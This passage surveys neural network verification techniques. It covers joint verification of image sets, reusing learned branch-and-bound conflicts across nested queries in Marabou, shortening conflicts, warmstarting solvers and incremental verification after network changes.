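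BaVerLy would correctly find that neither image is robust. Its encoding can't express the shared perturbation, because exactly one Iⱼ is 1, so each solution covers only one image. An exact relational query needs a copy of the network for each image, with the same d in every copy. For 20 images on ConvSmall, that query needs up to 20 × 3,604 = 72,080 on/off variables. BaVerLy's joint query has at most 100 for the neurons after the split, plus one per image and a few for the output.

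The two kinds of verification can still be combined. If an image is robust by itself, no shared perturbation can fool the network on it. RACoon, the tool by Banerjee and Singh, therefore first runs an ordinary verifier and sets aside every image it proves robust. For the remaining images, it takes a weighted average of their linear lower bounds, as in the example, and adjusts the weights and the slopes of the ReLU bounds together. If the average is never negative, then under every shared perturbation the network still classifies at least one image in the group correctly.

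On a PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1, verifying images separately guaranteed that an average of 70.5% of the images in a set of 20 would be classified correctly under any shared perturbation. RACoon, which verifies the images jointly, raised the guarantee to 77% in about four seconds per set. On another network, trained for provable robustness, it raised the guarantee from 69% to 85.5%.

RACoon computes bounds once and doesn't split cases. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, by Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, adds branch-and-bound. Splitting neurons in all copies of the network at once multiplies the cases, which doesn't happen with separate queries. With three images and 1,000 cases in total, each image gets only about 10, since 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Splitting each image's copy independently gives each one about 333 cases but loses some of the links between the copies.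 RABBit runs both ways of splitting and combines the results in a final MILP.

Other relational properties don't fix the inputs. Global robustness, for example, requires that any two similar inputs in a given domain have similar outputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the difference between the two runs at every neuron and splits on whether that difference is positive or negative. Across 817 problems, an existing method without splitting solved 115. Adding splits on differences solved 204 more, whereas adding the usual splits on individual neurons solved 93 or 98 more, depending on how the tool chose the neurons. The usual splits did better only on the CIFAR-10 network, mainly when the two inputs had to be very close together.

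## Reusing learned conflicts between nested queries

Joint queries require the user to have all the inputs at the start. In a radius search or input splitting, each query depends on the answer to the previous one, so a tool can only reuse information from earlier queries. Elsaleh and colleagues save the cases that a branch-and-bound verifier has ruled out and load them into later queries about the same network.

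### What a conflict rules out

Let X be a query's input region and Y its set of forbidden outputs. A violating input is an input in X whose output lies in Y. A conflict for the query is a combination of on/off neuron settings that no violating input can have, though other inputs may have it. When branch-and-bound proves that a branch contains no violating input, the settings that define the branch form a conflict.

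A conflict learned at a small ε may not hold at a larger one, as a network with one neuron shows. Its input x lies between −ε and ε, and its output is the margin 0.05 − ReLU(x), which must stay above zero. With the neuron off, the margin is 0.05, so "off" is a conflict at every ε. With the neuron on, the margin is 0.05 − x, and the property fails once x can reach 0.05. At ε = 0.04, "on" is also a conflict, and the two conflicts together prove the property. At ε = 0.06, "on" is no longer a conflict, because inputs from 0.05 to 0.06 violate the property.

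A conflict can hold at one radius and fail at a larger one, so Elsaleh and colleagues restrict reuse to refinements. Query 2 refines query 1 if both concern the same network, with X₂ ⊆ X₁ and Y₂ ⊆ Y₁. Every conflict for query 1 is then also a conflict for query 2.

To prove this, suppose a set of settings c is a conflict for query 1 but not for query 2. Then some input x in X₂ has all the settings in c and an output in Y₂. This x also lies in X₁, and its output lies in Y₁. Both queries use the same network, so x turns the same neurons on and off in each. So x is a violating input for query 1 with all the settings in c, which contradicts the assumption that c is a conflict for query 1.

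The result also covers changes to the property. Suppose a verifier times out while checking whether any of the nine other digits can outscore the 7. The conflicts it learned still hold for the narrower query of whether the 1 can outscore the 7, but conflicts learned on the narrower query may not hold for the wider one. Elsaleh and colleagues allow for this kind of refinement, though all three of their experiments change only the input region.

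If the verifier proved query 1, it does not need to search query 2, because a proof for one region also holds for every region inside it. Inherited conflicts can therefore help only when the earlier query ended in a violation or a timeout.

### The procedure

Elsaleh and colleagues store the conflicts outside the verifier, in a component that several queries share. The component uses a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a set of true/false conditions can all hold at once. A conflict such as "neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off" becomes the condition "neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is on".

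1. Each query comes with a list of earlier queries from which it may inherit. The component resets the SAT solver and loads their conflicts.
2. At each node of the search tree, the verifier first runs its ordinary bound propagation. If the bounds rule out a violation, it records the branch as a new conflict, unless the same query already has a conflict that is a subset of it.
3. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier passes all the neuron settings known at this node to the SAT solver. These include settings that the bounds have forced as well as those chosen by splitting.
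4. If the settings contradict the conflicts, the verifier closes the branch. Otherwise the solver returns any further settings that the conflicts force, and the verifier adds them to its bounds.
5. The verifier then splits on a neuron that is still undecided.

Closing a branch this way is sound because the settings of any violating input satisfy every condition in the solver. If no complete set of settings within the branch satisfies them all, the branch contains no violation. Forcing a setting is sound for the same reason, and it also tightens the bounds by removing the slack at that neuron.

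### A radius search

Suppose the largest safe radius lies between 0 and 0.16. The search begins at 0.08 and finds a violating image at exactly that distance. The next query, at 0.04, reuses the conflicts learned at 0.08 and ends in a proof. The search then moves to 0.06, where it can reuse conflicts from 0.08 but not from 0.04.

The conflicts learned at radius 0.04 cannot be reused in the rest of the search. The proof raises the lower limit to 0.04, so every later radius is larger, and conflicts can be reused only at smaller radii. The same is true after every successful proof.

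A timeout changes neither limit. If the query at 0.06 times out, the procedure tries 0.05, which inherits conflicts from both 0.06 and 0.08. If that also times out, it tries 0.07, which inherits conflicts only from 0.08.

A proof leaves the most complete set of conflicts, one for every branch of the tree that the verifier had to close. A query that ends in a violation leaves conflicts only from the branches closed before the verifier found it. In the one-neuron network at ε = 0.08, a verifier that tries the neuron's "on" case first finds the violation immediately and records no conflicts. Many verifiers begin with a quick attack that searches directly for a violating input, and if it succeeds, there are no conflicts to reuse.

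### Three experiments

Elsaleh and colleagues built the method into Marabou, a complete verifier that runs on CPUs, and compared it with a version of Marabou that starts each query from scratch. In the table, a deduction is either a branch that the SAT solver closed or a neuron setting that it forced.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts recorded, average | Deductions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
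| Radius search, 1,000 MNIST images | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting, 491 queries | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Smallest feature sets, 70 traffic signs | 848.5 features | 844.2 features | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The radius searches used a small fully connected network and a precision of 0.001. With reuse, they ran 1.35 times as fast and solved 25 more images, but more than four fifths of the images remained unsolved with or without it.

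The input-splitting queries came from a project that trains a neural network to certify a spacecraft's docking controller. The certificate assigns a number to each state of the spacecraft, and if this number behaves as required along every path, the craft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. Training alternates between adjusting the certificate and verifying it, and adds every violation to the training data. One complete run produced 680 queries. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 that Marabou solved without splitting, because those cases had no conflicts to inherit. Leaving them out hardly affects the result, since each took less than 5 seconds, for a total of at most about 16 minutes, while reuse cut the total for the others from roughly 11.5 hours to 6.

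Splitting suits conflict reuse better than a radius search, because splitting never returns to a larger region. Marabou splits a query only after it times out, and both halves are refinements of the original query. Every conflict recorded before the timeout can therefore be reused in both halves and in any queries split from them.

For the traffic-sign explanations, Elsaleh and colleagues tried 1,000 images, but only 70 produced conflicts in queries that ended in a violation or a timeout. On those 70, reuse made the final explanations 0.5% smaller and helped more with how quickly they shrank. For about the first 20 seconds, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, but after that the version with reuse tended to lead. The researchers attribute the early lag to the work of recording conflicts.

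The published procedure for this task also repeats some queries. For example, if freeing features 1 to 4 together fails but freeing 1 and 2 succeeds, the procedure then tries to add 3 and 4, which repeats the failed query. If the first attempt found a violating image, a tool that had stored the image could answer the repeated query immediately. If the first attempt timed out, the verifier can use the inherited conflicts to avoid closing the same branches again.

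### How a few deductions can save so much time

The measured savings look surprisingly large for 8.2 deductions per radius search and 1.7 per splitting task. In the radius search, Marabou with reuse recorded a conflict about every 2.2 seconds. At that rate, the 82 seconds saved correspond to about 38 closed branches, or nearly five per deduction. The same calculation for input splitting gives about four per deduction. These are crude estimates, since the verifier also spends time on branches it never closes.

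One deduction can replace several branches because the SAT solver combines conflicts. Suppose the query at 0.08 closed these three branches before it found a violation with neuron 1 off:

- 1 on, 2 on
- 1 on, 2 off, 3 on
- 1 on, 2 off, 3 off

In the query at 0.06, the verifier fixes neuron 1 on and computes bounds, which are inconclusive. The first conflict forces neuron 2 off, the second then forces neuron 3 off, and that contradicts the third. The solver closes the branch after one bound computation, whereas the old search needed five. The order in which the new query splits the neurons doesn't matter.

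Time limits can amplify the effect of reusing conflicts in input splitting. The limit was 5 seconds for the first attempt at each query, 7.5 for each half, 11.25 for each quarter, and so on. If every attempt down to the quarters times out, the verifier spends 5 + 15 + 45 = 65 seconds on them. If a few deductions from reused conflicts let both halves finish just in time, it spends at most 20. The measured speedup of 1.92 may therefore depend on this schedule, and Elsaleh and colleagues tested no other.

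Some of the time saved may not come from reusing conflicts. In an appendix, Elsaleh and colleagues describe a change to Marabou that keeps the encoded network in memory between queries and swaps only the input and output constraints, but they don't say there whether the baseline had this change too. They also describe the splitting counts as averages per task in one place and per attempt in another. If the counts are per attempt, each task had more deductions than the table suggests and each deduction saved less.

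The experiments didn't include a verifier that runs on a GPU. Such a verifier bounds many branches at once, so calling a SAT solver separately for each branch could slow it down.

### Shorter conflicts

The recorded conflicts can include settings that did not help close the branch. Elsaleh and colleagues leave finding minimal conflicts to future work, along with using frequent conflicts to choose which neuron to split next.

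A conflict that lists every split on its branch cannot close any other branch of the same query's search tree, because every other branch splits the other way on at least one of the listed neurons. A shorter conflict can close other branches of that tree and is also more likely to apply in the next query.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, shorten conflicts by examining the proof that closed the branch. Their small example has three inputs between 0 and 1 and two neurons,

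v₁ = ReLU(i₁ − i₂) and v₂ = ReLU(2i₂ + i₃),

with output o = v₂ − v₁, and outputs of −2 or less are forbidden. When v₁ is on, it equals i₁ − i₂. Because v₂ is never below 2i₂ + i₃,

o ≥ 3i₂ + i₃ − i₁ ≥ −1,

so the branch contains no violation. Now let the inputs range from −0.1 to 1.1, which makes v₂ unstable, and suppose the verifier splits v₂ first. When it reaches the branch with both neurons on, the same inequality gives o ≥ −1.5 and closes it. The proof made no use of v₂'s setting, so the conflict is just "v₁ on", and it also closes the branch with v₂ off and v₁ on.

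Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, derive short conflicts before the search starts. Their method fixes each unstable neuron first on and then off, and runs a quick bound computation each time, so 500 unstable neurons take 1,000 computations. If the bounds rule out a setting, that setting is a conflict by itself. If the bounds force another neuron on or off, the original setting and the opposite of the forced one form a conflict. The verifier uses these conflicts to shorten the longer ones it finds during the search. Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN and proved up to 34% more instances.

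Both methods work within one query, but the refinement theorem also applies to the conflicts they find. A radius search could derive short conflicts at its largest radius and reuse them at every smaller one, though running the methods again on a smaller region might find more.

GPU verifiers could use inherited conflicts without a SAT solver. Davis and Wu describe how α,β-CROWN turns a conflict into a linear inequality over the neurons' on/off variables, each relaxed to lie between 0 and 1. For the conflict "neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off", the inequality is r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0. It can tighten the bounds before the verifier has split either neuron. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) extends bound propagation so that all branches can share one set of these inequalities, even though each branch has fixed different neurons. Loading the inequalities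 from an earlier, wider query would also be sound.

### When the region grows

The proof in the *PICID* example also suggests a way around the one-way rule. If every input may range from −δ to 1 + δ, the same inequality gives o ≥ −1 − 5δ, which stays above −2 when δ is below 0.2. A tool that stored the inequality with the conflict could recheck the conflict on a larger region by evaluating one sum. A radius search could then reuse some conflicts from a successful proof at the next, larger radius. Isac and colleagues use their proofs to justify the answer to a single query and don't try this.

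Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, apply a similar idea to MILP solvers. For each node of a finished search tree, the solver can express the node's bound as a linear function of the constraints' right-hand-side constants. When those constants change, it recomputes the bounds and reopens only the nodes whose bounds are no longer good enough. The formulas stay valid only if nothing else in the problem changes. In the usual on/off encoding, a neuron's range limits multiply its on/off variable and grow with ε, so a tool would have to fix the limits at values wide enough for the largest ε it plans to test.

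Starting from earlier results cut the running time in most of the experiments and solved some instances that timed out when solved from scratch. It helped across different images, networks and radii. The experiments used SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that nobody had benchmarked against the best solvers on neural network verification, so the gains in a leading verifier could be quite different.

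A simpler option is to keep the old tree's splits and discard its conclusions. The tree's leaves together cover every on/off combination, whatever the region, so a new search can start from them instead of from the root. The verifier must compute a new bound for every leaf, but it skips the failed bounds higher up and doesn't have to choose the splits again.

Explanation searches are well suited to reuse between nested queries. Once the verifier proves that some features can vary freely, they stay free, and the next query adds more. Because the region grows, the conflicts from the earlier proof no longer apply, but the branches of its search tree still do. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, a tool that reuses branches between such queries. FaVeX also tests features in groups and looks for violations in a restricted part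 of the region, so its overall speedup doesn't come from reuse alone.

### When the network changes

IVAN, the tool that carries splits over to a modified network, starts from old branches in the same way. In the worked example in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), a search from scratch computes nine bounds, while starting from the old tree's five final branches takes five. IVAN first removes splits that improved the bounds very little, which reduces the number of bounds to three.

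The tree depends only on which neurons exist, so it remains usable after the weights change. A learned conflict can't be reused after such a change, because the proof of the refinement theorem assumes that the same input produces the same neuron settings and the same output in both queries. IVAN must therefore compute a new bound before it can skip any branch.

IVAN's speedup varied with the size of the change to the network. On a fully connected MNIST network, it was 4.43 times as fast as verification from scratch when the weights were rounded to 16 bits, and 2.02 times as fast with 8 bits. On one CIFAR-10 network with 8-bit weights, reusing the whole tree without removing any splits ran at 0.75 times the speed of verification from scratch. When an old tree has many unnecessary branches, the verifier must compute a bound for each, even if the new query would have been easy. Queries with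 small trees also gained little or ran slightly slower, but they took little time anyway.

Residual reasoning passes conflicts between networks that have a known relation. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) starts from a method that merges neurons to make a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output can't exceed a given limit, neither can the original's. If the verifier finds a violation that the original network doesn't share, the method splits a merged neuron back into two and tries again.

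Suppose the verifier closed the branch where a merged neuron is on, and increasing that neuron's value can only raise the output. After that neuron is split into a and b, "a on, b on" is a conflict in the larger network. If both were on for some violating input, the merged neuron would also have been on for that input, and the smaller network's output would have been at least as high.

The verifier can use such a conflict only if the two searches have made the same splits in the merged neuron's layer and all earlier layers. In later layers, the verifier must also have fixed every neuron in the direction that raises the output. For nested queries on a fixed network, the verifier can reuse conflicts without checking these conditions at each node.

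Elboher and colleagues tested the method on 1,080 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of two hours each. Timeouts fell from 125 to 102, and the verifier visited 21.5% fewer states of the search tree on average. Reuse was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences of up to five seconds as ties. Recording and applying the conflicts took 82 seconds of an average 885-second run, or about 9%.
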